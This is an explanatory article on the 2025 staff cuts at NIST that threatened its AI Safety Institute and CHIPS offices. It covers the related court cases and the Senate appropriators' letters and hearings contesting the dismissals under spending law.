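# Senate appropriators and the 2025 staff cuts at NIST that touched AI safety work

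## The AI Safety Institute, its director's departure and the senators who fund NIST

In February 2025, US news outlets reported that the Trump administration planned to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. The planned cuts included staff of NIST's small AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced AI models, and of the offices that handle federal money for the semiconductor industry. In early March, the government dismissed 73 people. The senators who write NIST's annual budget responded with letters and questions at a hearing, and later with instructions attached to the spending bills. Their leverage depended partly on the fact that the institute had been created by presidential direction, without a law of its own.

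### NIST and its AI Safety Institute

NIST works on measurement science and technical standards to make American industry more competitive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). It had roughly 3,400 employees in early 2025, according to Meyer's Fortune article *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025). It does not regulate AI companies. Its best-known earlier work on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, is a voluntary guide for organisations.

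In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Joe Biden gave the Commerce Department a set of tasks, and the department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to support them. The institute was announced in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, where the British government launched an institute of the same name.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose the AI Safety Institute's leaders in February 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* credited Elizabeth Kelly, the new director, with driving Biden's AI order. As an economic adviser in his White House, she had worked on its provisions on competition, privacy, workers and consumers. Kelly, a lawyer by training, had also served in the Obama White House and worked in financial technology, according to NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024). Elham Tabassi,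 who had led the work on the Risk Management Framework, became chief technology officer. Kelly said the institute would start with the tasks in Biden's order, though she hoped to build it into a "long-term asset". In April Raimondo added five more senior people, including Paul Christiano, formerly the head of alignment at OpenAI, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

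By January 2025 the institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let its staff test new models before release, Insurance Journal reported. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had signed up to help with its guidelines and standards, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla had not, Meyer noted. NIST had also published the institute's draft guidance for developers on evaluating and reducing the risks of their models.

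The institute put much of its effort into working with its foreign counterparts. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Members met in San Francisco that November, and Kelly attended, according to an Associated Press caption in the Clarke County Tribune.

Companies took part in this work by choice, and the institute had no legal power to compel them. In July 2026, after the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described much the same position, with no AI company or federal agency legally required to listen to it. A regulator that loses half its inspectors still has its legal powers, but the institute had little besides its staff's skill and the companies' goodwill, so a plan to dismiss recent hires threatened most of what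 it had.

### The CHIPS offices and the probationary staff

NIST had taken on another large job in the same years, and the offices responsible for it had political troubles unrelated to AI. Congress provided money to rebuild US semiconductor manufacturing in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The CHIPS offices at NIST award and oversee the grants to manufacturers and run a semiconductor research and development programme. Axios (2025) reported that President Trump had repeatedly attacked the scheme and that Howard Lutnick, his choice for commerce secretary, would not commit to paying out all the promised money.

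Federal employees who enter a new post normally serve a probationary period of one year, or two in some appointments, during which they have fewer protections against dismissal. Meyer reported that most of the AI Safety Institute's staff and most of the CHIPS staff were still on probation in February 2025. This is unsurprising for the institute, since Raimondo had named its first director only a year earlier and anyone who joined with the April 2024 group had not yet completed twelve months.

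A cut to probationary employees across NIST will therefore fall hardest on its newest units, whatever the people ordering it think of AI safety or semiconductors. That makes it difficult to infer a motive from the list of offices at risk. The effect on the institute's staff would have been the same whether or not the people ordering the cut were hostile to it.

### The senators who write NIST's budget

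Congress funds most federal agencies through twelve regular spending bills a year. In each chamber, the Appropriations Committee divides the drafting among subcommittees. The subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science and Related Agencies (the CJS subcommittee) drafts the bill that funds NIST, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the FBI.

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025. Jerry Moran of Kansas moved up to chair the subcommittee, according to the *119th Congress Committee Profile* from COSSA, an association of social scientists. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland replaced Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire as the subcommittee's senior Democrat, making him its ranking member. The Congressional Record's *Subcommittee Memberships of the Senate Committee on Appropriations for the 119th Congress* (2025) lists nine Republicans, including Susan Collins, who chairs the full committee,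 and eight Democrats. Van Hollen could write letters and question witnesses without Republican help, but with that split he needed at least one Republican vote to pass a contested amendment to a bill.

Van Hollen also had a constituency interest in NIST. It is in Maryland, as are the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and a large NASA centre, and he pointed this out when he took the post, according to Zhang (2025) in *Congress Selects New Top Appropriators for Science Agencies*. Moran's announced priorities were space exploration and science education.

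The subcommittee can instruct an agency in the text of the spending bill or in report language, meaning directions in the committee report or explanatory statement that accompanies the bill. Aherne (2023) explains in *Appropriations Report Language*, a Congressional Research Service guide, that report language does not bind an agency the way a statute does, because the Constitution requires both chambers to pass a law and present it to the president, and a committee report does not go through those steps.

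Agencies nonetheless tend to follow committee reports. Aherne cites the political scientist Richard Fenno, who wrote in 1966 that the reports are not law but that Congress expects agencies to regard them "almost as seriously". Agencies also have a practical reason to comply, because the people who wrote the report will write next year's budget. That pressure works less well on an administration that wants to shrink the agency than on officials who want to keep or enlarge their budgets.

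A direction of this kind often starts as a request. In late winter or early spring, after the president's budget proposal arrives, senators send the subcommittee the funding amounts and wording they want. The subcommittee may accept, alter or drop a request. Sometimes it moves wording that a senator wanted in the bill into the report, where it has less force. Committee members can amend the draft report when they meet to debate the bill. The full Senate cannot amend the report directly, but senators can offer changes to the bill that override the report.

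House and Senate negotiators then settle a final bill and usually issue an explanatory statement with it. This statement is stronger evidence of what Congress intended than either committee's report. If the statement does not address a direction that neither side disputed, the agency should normally still follow the original report. Congress can also give a passage of the report statutory force by adding a sentence to the act itself.

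The institute's first dedicated money came through the explanatory statement accompanying the fiscal 2024 spending law. The law gave NIST's main research account $1.080 billion, and the statement allowed NIST to use up to $10 million of that, a little under 1 percent, for the institute. It set no minimum. Congress didn't vote on the bill until March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year, which had begun in October 2023. MeriTalk reported that the bill trimmed NIST's overall budget. For comparison, Anthropic had called in April 2023, before the institute existed, for $15 million to support NIST's work on AI measurement and standards, according to VentureBeat.

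No statute established the institute. Senators proposed one in the U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), which devoted a section to the institute, but the bill did not become law. The renamed centre still had no statute in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to provide one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A commerce secretary could therefore rename or close the institute without asking Congress to repeal anything, though the spending laws contain rules about notifying the appropriators of some reorganisations and staff cuts.

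When the dismissals came, the senators also had no new regular spending bill to which they could attach instructions. Congress had not passed a regular Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill for fiscal 2025 when the year began, and on 15 March 2025 Trump signed a law that continued most of the 2024 amounts. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's research account lost $223 million under that law, the same amount Congress had put into the account for members' local projects the year before. The Senate committee did not produce its next CJS bill until July.

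### From the revoked order to the Paris summit

Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and quickly revoked Biden's AI order, which had given the institute its first tasks. As Meyer pointed out, the revocation did not abolish the institute. By 10 February, Axios was describing NIST's work under the order as waning.

NIST had also lost its own director, Laurie Locascio, who left in January to run the American National Standards Institute, a nonprofit that administers industry standards. Craig Burkhardt, a former chief counsel for technology at the Commerce Department, became acting director. He could legally serve for up to 210 days from the start of the vacancy, and Trump had not yet nominated a permanent director.

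The new administration's attitude to the institute was unclear at this point. At his confirmation hearing in late January, Lutnick had praised NIST's AI expertise and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach to AI, built on standards, like the one NIST had developed for cybersecurity. If he meant it, he would have had some use for a body that tests models and writes guidelines.

On 5 February Kelly announced on LinkedIn that she was leaving that day. She wrote that the institute's "future is bright" and that no other group in the US government could match its technical expertise. Insurance Journal gave no reason for the departure, and Kelly did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Whitford (2025), in *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*, noted her ties to the Biden administration and her part in writing the 2023 order. Those ties make her departure soon after a change of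 president unsurprising, but they are not a documented reason for it. The planned dismissals were first reported two weeks later, on 19 February, and there is no evidence that Kelly's departure was part of the same decision. She later joined Anthropic, where she led its Beneficial Deployments team.

On 20 February Meyer wrote that neither the institute nor NIST had permanent leadership, which left Burkhardt, in an acting role, as the senior official above the institute's staff. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as head of the renamed centre, according to Transformer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Chris Fall, who was appointed to the post that April, was resigning.

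The institute's staff also missed the next big international AI meeting, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation, which included two officials from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. People close to the planning told Reuters that the administration had cancelled the trips of the institute's representatives (*Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff*, 2025). It had also scrapped plans for Homeland Security officials and other Commerce officials to attend.

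Even so, the institute's absence was a change, since it had helped build the international network a few months before. Vance called for less regulation of AI at the summit, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain did not sign either, and within days it renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and disinformation from its work.

Members of Congress were already writing to Burkhardt by then, though not about the institute. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had given him until 14 February to answer questions about Trump's orders to dismantle diversity programmes. Axios reported that she complained that NIST appeared willing to carry out Trump's policies without protest.

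## The planned dismissal of about 500 people and the 73 who were dismissed

### The reports of 19 February

On 19 February 2025, two weeks after Kelly left the AI Safety Institute, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that all of its probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. The 497 included 74 postdoctoral researchers, 57 percent of the CHIPS staff working on manufacturing incentives and 67 percent of those on research and development. Axios gave no number for the AI Safety Institute but described it as "gutted", which dismissing every probationary employee would have done.

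Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, was more cautious. It reported that some employees had received verbal notice, but some of its sources said officials had not yet decided how far the cuts would go. It gave the same proportions as Axios for the CHIPS offices, but reported only that staff at the institute "could also face cuts". Within days, an article in Lawfare described the 497 dismissals as a plan that Trump had announced, although the number came from unnamed sources.

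### Who lost their jobs on 3 March

The Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary NIST employees on Monday 3 March, about 15 percent of the number reported in February. Axios reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that the 73 included no technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same two figures and reports that Commerce also dismissed staff of its National Technical Information Service. Neither outlet identified the offices of the other 31 NIST employees.

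The CHIPS incentives office, which oversees $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies, lost about 60 people to dismissals and resignations in about a week. The Reuters reporters Freifeld, Shepardson and Alper, in *US CHIPS Act office lays off about a third of its staff*, put the dismissals at about 40. Those employees received emails at about 2 p.m. and were out by 4 p.m. Another 20 or so had left the week before through the deferred resignation programme, under which the administration kept paying people for some months if they agreed to resign. The office had 140 employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration reportedly fires dozens of staffers from CHIPS Act office* (2025), so it lost roughly 43 percent of its staff. The February plan had been to cut 57 percent.

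The CHIPS research staff seem to have lost far fewer people than the two-thirds planned. If about 40 of the 42 CHIPS dismissals were in the incentives office, the research side lost only a few people that day. Nextgov reported that one dismissed employee claimed two-thirds of all CHIPS staff had gone, but the Reuters numbers do not support that.

Neither Axios nor Nextgov reported whether any of the 73 worked at the AI Safety Institute. The absence of technical staff among the 73 suggests that the people who tested models kept their jobs. The policy analyst Dean Ball similarly wrote in early March, in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition". The institute could still have lost one or two policy or administrative staff without it appearing in these accounts.

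Commerce did not publicly explain why the number shrank. The simplest explanation is that 497 was a list of people NIST could dismiss easily, and officials had not yet chosen among them when the list leaked. The department was selective elsewhere too. In court filings later that month, it reported dismissing 791 of its roughly 9,000 probationary and trial-period employees, or about 9 percent, according to CBS News' *Court records show how many federal workers were fired and rehired*. The institute could therefore have survived without a special decision to protect it.

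Axios reported that some employees in the CHIPS offices stayed because the government was still paying out money to companies, and SiliconANGLE reported that the dismissals spared the staff who negotiated with chipmakers. Outside pressure and a court ruling on 27 February may also have made officials more careful, but the only evidence for this is that both came before the dismissals.

### Resignations that spring

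Only about 80 people at NIST took the deferred resignation offer in 2025, a small share of the year's departures, according to Zhang (2026) in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*. If the counts are comparable, the 20 people from the CHIPS incentives office made up about a quarter of them. Todd Fisher, the office's chief investment officer, resigned the same week, though a source told Freifeld and colleagues that his departure had been planned for months.

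Cybersecurity Dive reported that Matthew Scholl, who headed NIST's Computer Security Division, left along with the leaders of two of its groups and roughly ten other staff. It connected the departures to the administration's downsizing and described concern about NIST's work on quantum computing and AI. A cut aimed at probationary employees would probably not have affected such experienced managers.

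There is no published count of how many people resigned from the AI Safety Institute that spring, but it could spare few. Rob Reich, a political scientist on loan to the government from Stanford, worked full time at the institute until January. He recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that it was "always a very small staff".

### The administration's reasons

The campaign against probationary employees began on the first day of Trump's term, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, sent a memo suggesting that agencies consider dismissing them. Their weaker protections made them a natural target for cost-cutting, according to Hyperdimensional. In his executive order of 11 February, Trump gave the broader aim as eliminating "waste, bloat, and insularity", according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns*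 (2025).

The government gave a different legal justification, that the dismissals were based on performance, which is a permitted ground for ending someone's probation. *Judges Order Immediate Re-hiring of Fired Probationary Employees* (Zhang, 2025) reports that a Justice Department lawyer said in court that political appointees at each agency had made the decisions because they wanted to comply with the administration's priorities. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because if an appointee dismisses hundreds of people to meet a presidential priority, it is unlikely that anyone has looked at how well each of them worked. Two federal judges came to much the same view in March.

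None of this explains why NIST in particular should lose staff. NIST and Commerce did not answer Meyer's questions in February, and Commerce did not answer Reuters in March. When the first reports appeared, Axios could not tell whether the administration was targeting the institute's staff for their work or because they were the easiest to fire. The events of 3 March fit the second explanation better, since an administration that wanted to close the institute could have dismissed nearly everyone there that day.

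### Objections from outside the Senate

AI policy groups responded first. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, argued that probationary status was a poor guide to whom NIST could spare. He said the government had only recently begun serious work on AI safety, so most of the NIST experts who understood the gravest risks had recently left the private sector. He asked senior officials to make exceptions and called the savings "trivial", which is a fair description for the institute, given its $10 million ceiling.

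Other groups focused on competition. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Meyer that eliminating the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called cuts at NIST "a gift to China".

Ball defended the institute even though he was a critic of Biden's AI policy. In Hyperdimensional, he argued that the previous administration had stretched "AI safety" to cover everything from biased algorithms to human extinction, and had made the subject needlessly partisan. Many people in Washington wrongly believed that the institute helped censor AI systems. Its work was testing whether advanced models could help someone cause a catastrophe, which Ball considered an obvious job for government. He wanted its budget increased and saw no point in closing it, because officials would then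 have to rebuild the same capacity elsewhere.

The technology trade associations wrote to Lutnick on 10 March in terms that a Trump appointee could accept. They traced NIST's AI work to an executive order from Trump's first term and praised the department's "light-touch, non-regulatory approach", according to FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball, tech groups warn*. They warned that downsizing NIST would affect the industry's ability to lead globally. The eight signatories included TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, as well as Carson's and Green-Lowe's organisations, which had already objected. A separate coalition led by the Telecommunications Industry Association had written to Lutnick about cybersecurity four days earlier, telling him that NIST risked losing its top talent, Broadband Breakfast reported.

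The White House had meanwhile told agencies to submit plans by 13 March for reductions in force, the formal layoffs that can reach permanent staff as well as new ones. On 11 March House Science Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to Burkhardt, NIST's acting head, and called the probationary firings "a complete fiasco". They argued that Congress had provided money for NIST's staff, and that firing people until the agency could no longer function would break the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved. They asked for NIST's layoff plan as soon as the agency sent it to the White House, and for a briefing within a week. Lofgren and three colleagues, all Democrats, signed the letter and copied it to the committee's Republican leaders.

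A week later Lofgren introduced a bill to bar NIST from laying off staff or dismissing them without cause until Congress passed full-year funding for fiscal 2026. The bill went to the Science Committee and had not advanced eight months later, according to Congress.wiki (2025).

In a letter on 2 April, 22 House Democrats asked Lutnick four questions and requested answers by 16 April (Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney, *Reps. McClain Delaney; SST Ranking Member Lofgren; and Neguse Lead 19 Colleagues*, 2025). They wrote that Commerce was looking to cut as much as 20 percent of its staff, and asked how this would affect each office at NIST. Their most concrete example was the Atomic Spectroscopy Group, which reportedly faced abolition and whose database on the light emitted by atoms receives 70,000 queries a month. Two of the questions mentioned AI, one in connection with international standards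 and the other with a "global arms race". Neither this letter nor the one of 11 March mentions the AI Safety Institute by name. By then the institute's staff had survived the first round, and the members were defending NIST as a whole.

### The courts and the dismissed staff

Federal employees normally challenge a dismissal at the Merit Systems Protection Board, a quasi-judicial body within the executive branch. On 25 February the board temporarily reinstated six dismissed workers from various agencies. On 5 March it reinstated 5,714 Department of Agriculture employees for 45 days, according to FedScoop's *Agencies that fired 25,000 federal workers comply with court-ordered reinstatements*. The decisions encouraged other challengers but did not directly help anyone at NIST.

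Unions and other organisations sued in federal court in California, arguing that OPM had ordered other agencies to fire people and had no authority to do so. Judge William Alsup agreed on 27 February and called the dismissals at several agencies "illegal, invalid", according to FedScoop's *NSF says it's reinstating fired probationary employees*. As worded, the order did not cover Commerce, which dismissed the 73 four days later. One of them complained to reporters that NIST "apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it". The National Science Foundation took back 84 of its 86 dismissed probationary staff, even though Alsup had dropped the agency from the written version of the order.

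The case that affected NIST began in Maryland on 6 March, when a group of states and the District of Columbia sued. They argued that the government's dismissals were in fact reductions in force. An agency planning a large enough layoff must warn the affected state so that the state can prepare to help people who lose their jobs, and the states had received no warning. Judge James Bredar accepted this argument on 13 March. According to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Workers at 18 Agencies Reinstated in Court Blow to Trump* (2025), Bredar found that the government had not assessed employees' performance individually. Bredar gave 18 agencies, including Commerce, until 17 March to reinstate their probationary staff.

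AIP's *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025) lists NIST among the agencies covered by the Maryland order. Commerce told the court that it had earlier brought back 27 of its 791 dismissed employees for operational reasons and had notified the other 764 that they were reinstated. The 791 should include the 73 from NIST, though the department did not break the total down by agency.

In a letter of 17 March, Commerce's acting general counsel, John Guenther, reinstated employees retroactively to the date of dismissal, with back pay, but placed them on administrative leave until the litigation ended. He warned that the department might dismiss them again, E&E News' *NOAA employees reinstated but remain on leave* reported. NIST's dismissed staff were back on the payroll but did no work for the CHIPS offices.

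On 1 April Bredar replaced the temporary order with a longer-lasting injunction that covered only employees who lived or worked in the states that had sued. NIST's two campuses are in Maryland and Colorado, which were both plaintiffs, so most of its dismissed staff probably remained protected. On 9 April an appeals court voted two to one to suspend the injunction, finding that Bredar probably lacked jurisdiction. Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers* (2025) pointed out that the judges did not decide whether the firings were legal. The Supreme Court had just suspended Alsup's reinstatement order because the organisations that brought that case lacked standing, meaning the right to sue.

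Commerce began dismissing people again within about a week, according to QOSHE's *Commerce refires probationary employees as court order lifts* (2025). Douglas and Volcovici of Reuters saw a memo in which Guenther told employees that the department was "reverting your termination action to its original effective date". Both reports concern National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration staff. Guenther was acting for the whole department, so the NIST employees very likely received the same notice, but no report directly confirms this.

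In September the appeals court ruled that the states had no standing and ordered Bredar to dismiss the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Maryland v. United States Department of Agriculture*. Zhang reported that a court eventually found the mass firings illegal but did not require the government to reinstate many of the people it had dismissed.

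## The subcommittee's letters and hearing, February to June 2025

Van Hollen, the CJS subcommittee's ranking member, based his objection on spending law, whereas the lawsuits over the dismissals relied on employment law. He argued that the Commerce Department could not make large staff cuts without first telling the committees that fund it. He wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shortly before the NIST dismissals of 3 March and again three days after them.

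### Van Hollen's two letters

On 26 February Van Hollen (2025) responded to reports that Commerce planned to dismiss thousands of people, which he said would be "flatly illegal". He cited the Merit Systems Protection Board's decision from the day before, but most of his letter was about two notice rules.

The first rule was Section 505 of the fiscal 2024 CJS spending law, which a stopgap law had kept in force. It requires agencies to give the House and Senate appropriations committees 15 days' notice of certain reprogrammings, which move money within an account away from the purpose Congress approved. The requirement applies if a reprogramming reduces funding for a programme by 10 percent or reduces "numbers of personnel by 10 percent". It also applies if the reprogramming results from general savings, including savings on staff, and changes an existing programme. The second rule, in the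 explanatory statement that accompanied the law, directs any agency planning a reduction in force to notify the committees by letter at least 30 days ahead.

Van Hollen wrote that the committees had received no notice, and he asked Lutnick for a meeting. If Section 505 applied to the 3 March dismissals, the department had already missed its deadline of 16 February.

Commerce began firing NOAA employees the next day. On 6 March Van Hollen (2025) wrote that the committee still had not heard from the department "despite repeated requests for information". He gave Lutnick until 12 March to supply a list of the dismissed probationary employees, with each person's position, specialties, length of service and reason for dismissal, and documents supporting that reason. He also asked what the dismissals would cost, how they would affect the department's work, and how Lutnick justified them under Section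 505 and the recent board and court orders. He asked separately about cancelled office leases.

Van Hollen did not mention AI in either letter. He named NIST only once, in the second letter, alongside the patent office as another bureau that had fired people. His examples of threatened work were weather prediction, fisheries surveys and tracking objects in space. Axios' *Senate appropriator pushes back on NOAA cuts* (2025) therefore treated the second letter as a story about NOAA. The emphasis is understandable, since NOAA had lost over 500 people by Van Hollen's later count and NIST had lost 73.

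Even so, Van Hollen had asked for each person's position, so a full answer would have shown whether any of the 73 worked at the AI Safety Institute. There is no record of such an answer. In June he told Lutnick that the department had failed to respond to virtually all inquiries from the committee's Democrats, citing both letters.

### The 10 percent threshold

Van Hollen did not calculate any percentages in his letters. NIST had about 3,400 employees, so the 10 percent threshold for the whole agency would be about 340 people. The February plan to dismiss 497 people, or 14.6 percent, would have crossed it, but the 73 dismissals in March came to only 2.1 percent. Counting the whole department does not support his case either, because Commerce dismissed less than 10 percent even of its probationary staff.

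Section 505 also allows a narrower count, because the phrase about personnel directly follows "any program, project, or activity". The Department of Commerce's *Reprogramming and/or Transfer(s) of Budgetary and Personnel Resources* (2017), an internal order, defines that term as the most specific budget item in the committees' reports, the explanatory statement or the department's budget justification. The result varies greatly with the unit chosen.

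| Unit | Share of staff in the February plan | Share dismissed on 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| All of NIST | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| CHIPS incentives office | 57% | About 29% |
| CHIPS research staff | 67% | Probably a few people |
| AI Safety Institute | Most, if all probationary staff went | No dismissals reported |

Van Hollen's best example is the CHIPS incentives office, where about 40 of 140 staff were dismissed. The department could reply that the office's money came from the CHIPS and Science Act, while Section 505 covers money from the annual CJS law and from "previous appropriations Acts". It is debatable whether the CHIPS money falls under that phrase.

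The AI Safety Institute could also reasonably count as a separate item, since the 2024 explanatory statement named a separate amount for it. Dismissing all of its probationary staff would have far exceeded 10 percent, but there is no evidence that the actual dismissals did.

Van Hollen's one alternative was the clause on general savings, which has no percentage threshold. A smaller staff cut could trigger it by changing a programme that Congress had approved, but he would still have had to show that the department had reprogrammed money.

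### Whether dismissals require notice

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress and issues opinions on spending law, had already interpreted Section 505 in a case at Commerce. GAO's *Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General* (2020) concerned a 2018 reorganisation in which the inspector general's office created a chief of staff post and rearranged its audit work without notifying the committees. GAO found the budget subdivisions that Congress had relied on in the office's budget justification, which divided the money into three programmes and also by type of expense, such as salaries and equipment. Because the office had not moved money between programmes or types of expense, GAO concluded that the office did not have to give notice.

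The department's best argument is that when NIST dismisses someone, the unspent salary at first stays in the same budget line. NIST reprograms the money only if it spends it on a different programme or a different type of expense, such as contractors. The committees could not easily check whether NIST had done so, because by June the department had sent them only a two-page spending plan for the year.

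Van Hollen could have cited the department's own order in reply. It requires each unit to keep an operating plan showing spending and staffing for every programme, and it treats any change to those plans as a reprogramming or a transfer. By that definition, dismissing more than a quarter of an office could count as one even before any money moves. But the order lets the department's Office of Budget decide whether to notify Congress, and its definition does not determine what the statute means.

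Commerce had also once treated a breach of Section 505 as a serious offence. It reported to GAO that the National Weather Service had moved money between programmes in fiscal 2010 and 2011 without notice, including up to $9.3 million in fiscal 2010. Since Section 505 makes reprogrammed money unavailable until the committees have been told, Commerce concluded that the service had violated the Antideficiency Act by spending it, and referred the matter to the Justice Department. Commerce also accepted that Section 505 had carried over under a full-year continuing law, which supports Van Hollen's view that the rule still applied in 2025. But Van Hollen had no evidence that NIST had moved money, as the weather service clearly had.

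The 30-day directive applies even when no money is moved, but only to reductions in force. The department said it was dismissing people because they were individually unsuited to their jobs. A week after Van Hollen's second letter, Judge Bredar found that the firings were in fact reductions in force, which would have rebutted the department's account, but his ruling did not stand on appeal.

Even if Bredar was right about the firings, the directive is not part of the statute. It appears in the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* (2024), named for Patty Murray, who then chaired the Appropriations Committee. Van Hollen said the directive "indicates congressional intent", which is accurate but does not make it a legal duty.

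His complaint that the subcommittee had no chance to "approve or deny" the dismissals was weaker still. GAO's *Office of Personnel Management* (2022) dealt with a similar rule in a different spending law, after OPM had closed an office and moved its functions elsewhere without consulting the appropriators. GAO found that OPM had broken the law by failing to consult, but that the requirement to obtain the committees' approval was not binding. It relied on *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot veto executive decisions without passing a law. GAO added that agencies that ignore such requirements risk "strained relations with Congress".

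Calling the 73 dismissals at NIST "flatly illegal" therefore overstated what Section 505 could establish. Van Hollen had a plausible claim about the CHIPS incentives office, and would have had a stronger one if the February plan had gone ahead. Neither GAO decision concerned mass firings, and the court cases involved other laws, so whether the dismissals violated Section 505 remains unsettled.

### Moran and the other Republicans

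Van Hollen alone signed the two letters. On 27 March, he and Moran, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, made a narrower written request to Lutnick for the layoff and reorganisation plans that Commerce had submitted to the White House. Moran could ask for those plans without taking a position on whether the earlier dismissals were legal. Ten weeks later, Van Hollen said they had received no response.

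Other Republican appropriators were more publicly active when a cut threatened something in their own state. Axios reported that in early March Tom Cole, chair of the House Appropriations Committee, announced that a weather radar centre in his Oklahoma district would stay open. Its lease had been on a list of those to be cancelled. The AI Safety Institute had no comparable local constituency.

### The hearing on 4 June 2025

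Moran chaired a hearing on the department's budget on 4 June, with Lutnick as the only witness, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *A Review of the President’s Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Moran opened by saying he supported the administration's effort to save money, but then objected to parts of the proposal, which would cut NIST's budget by $325 million and eliminate the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST programme that helps small and medium-sized manufacturers. He also told Lutnick that the department had not provided the spending plan the law required, according to the transcript in Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*.

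Van Hollen said the subcommittee had had a "very different and broken relationship" with the department since Trump took office, at least when Democrats asked for information. He said Commerce had illegally fired nearly 1,000 employees. He described one of them, Carrie, a Maryland woman who had worked on the CHIPS programme. The department fired her while she was recovering from spinal surgery, reinstated her after a court order and then fired her again. It also cancelled her health insurance retroactively, leaving her to pay for the surgery. Her case suggests that the second round of dismissals in April included CHIPS staff as well as NOAA staff.

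Carrie's story was the closest anyone came to discussing the dismissals at NIST. Van Hollen asked for the layoff plans, and Lutnick said he would consider "what information we can give you that makes sense". When Van Hollen pressed him, Lutnick said the department would follow the law. Lutnick also said he did not know what was in the unanswered letters, and promised to answer them within a week "to the extent I can". Moran allowed Van Hollen to enter the letters into the hearing record.

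The manufacturing programme drew much more attention. Lutnick told Moran that such programmes were decades old and tended to be outdated now that manufacturing technology was "AI-driven". Jeanne Shaheen, the New Hampshire Democrat, answered that the centre in her state already helped companies use AI. Jack Reed of Rhode Island cited an estimate that the programme had created or retained 108,000 jobs in fiscal 2024, and two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jeff Merkley, also defended it. Lutnick said his inspector general had found waste and excessive salaries at some centres, but told Shaheen that the programme's core elements were fine. *Commerce Secretary Lutnick defends plans to cut NIST manufacturing program* (Friedman, 2025) described the criticism as bipartisan, but Moran was the only Republican who pressed Lutnick on the programme.

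Among the other Republicans, Susan Collins asked about lobster regulations and Canadian tariffs, Deb Fischer about rural broadband, and Katie Britt about carmakers and aircraft. John Kennedy and Lindsey Graham spent their time on trade.

Some Republicans did worry about staffing when it affected weather forecasting. Lisa Murkowski said the weather service was about 40 percent short of staff in Alaska. Moran had visited a forecasting office in Kansas that had been unable to operate around the clock since early May. He thanked Lutnick for exempting such offices from the hiring freeze and asked him to support a bill to make the exemption permanent. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had agreed to co-sponsor it. So members of both parties were willing to defend Commerce employees when the public could see the effects of losing them.

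AI came up mainly in questions about exports. Coons and Van Hollen questioned Lutnick about a deal to supply advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. Nobody asked about the AI Safety Institute, although the department renamed it CAISI that month.

Moran returned to the missing spending plan at the end of the hearing. Lutnick maintained that the department had filed what the law required, and Moran asked him to have his staff find out where the plan was.

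### The hearing in spring 2026

Lutnick returned the following spring to defend the fiscal 2027 budget request. In Rev's *Commerce Department Budget Hearing*, Van Hollen said the administration now wanted to cut NIST by 54 percent and again wanted to eliminate the manufacturing programme. Coons objected to a $120 million cut to NIST's scientific and technical research. Lutnick replied that measurement science came first at NIST and that the agency had drifted into work outside its core purpose.

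Reed also challenged a proposed 32 percent cut to NIST's quantum research, and Kirsten Gillibrand of New York argued that the government needed its own expertise for national security. Lutnick said private companies were now investing heavily in the field and that the CHIPS research office would support them. Gillibrand replied that a private company could sell its technology to an adversary.

Moran responded to the dispute over the manufacturing programme by inviting the inspector general to explain the programme's problems to the subcommittee, so that members could fix them. Senator Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia also asked Lutnick about the programme, though her office put broadband first in its account of her questions.

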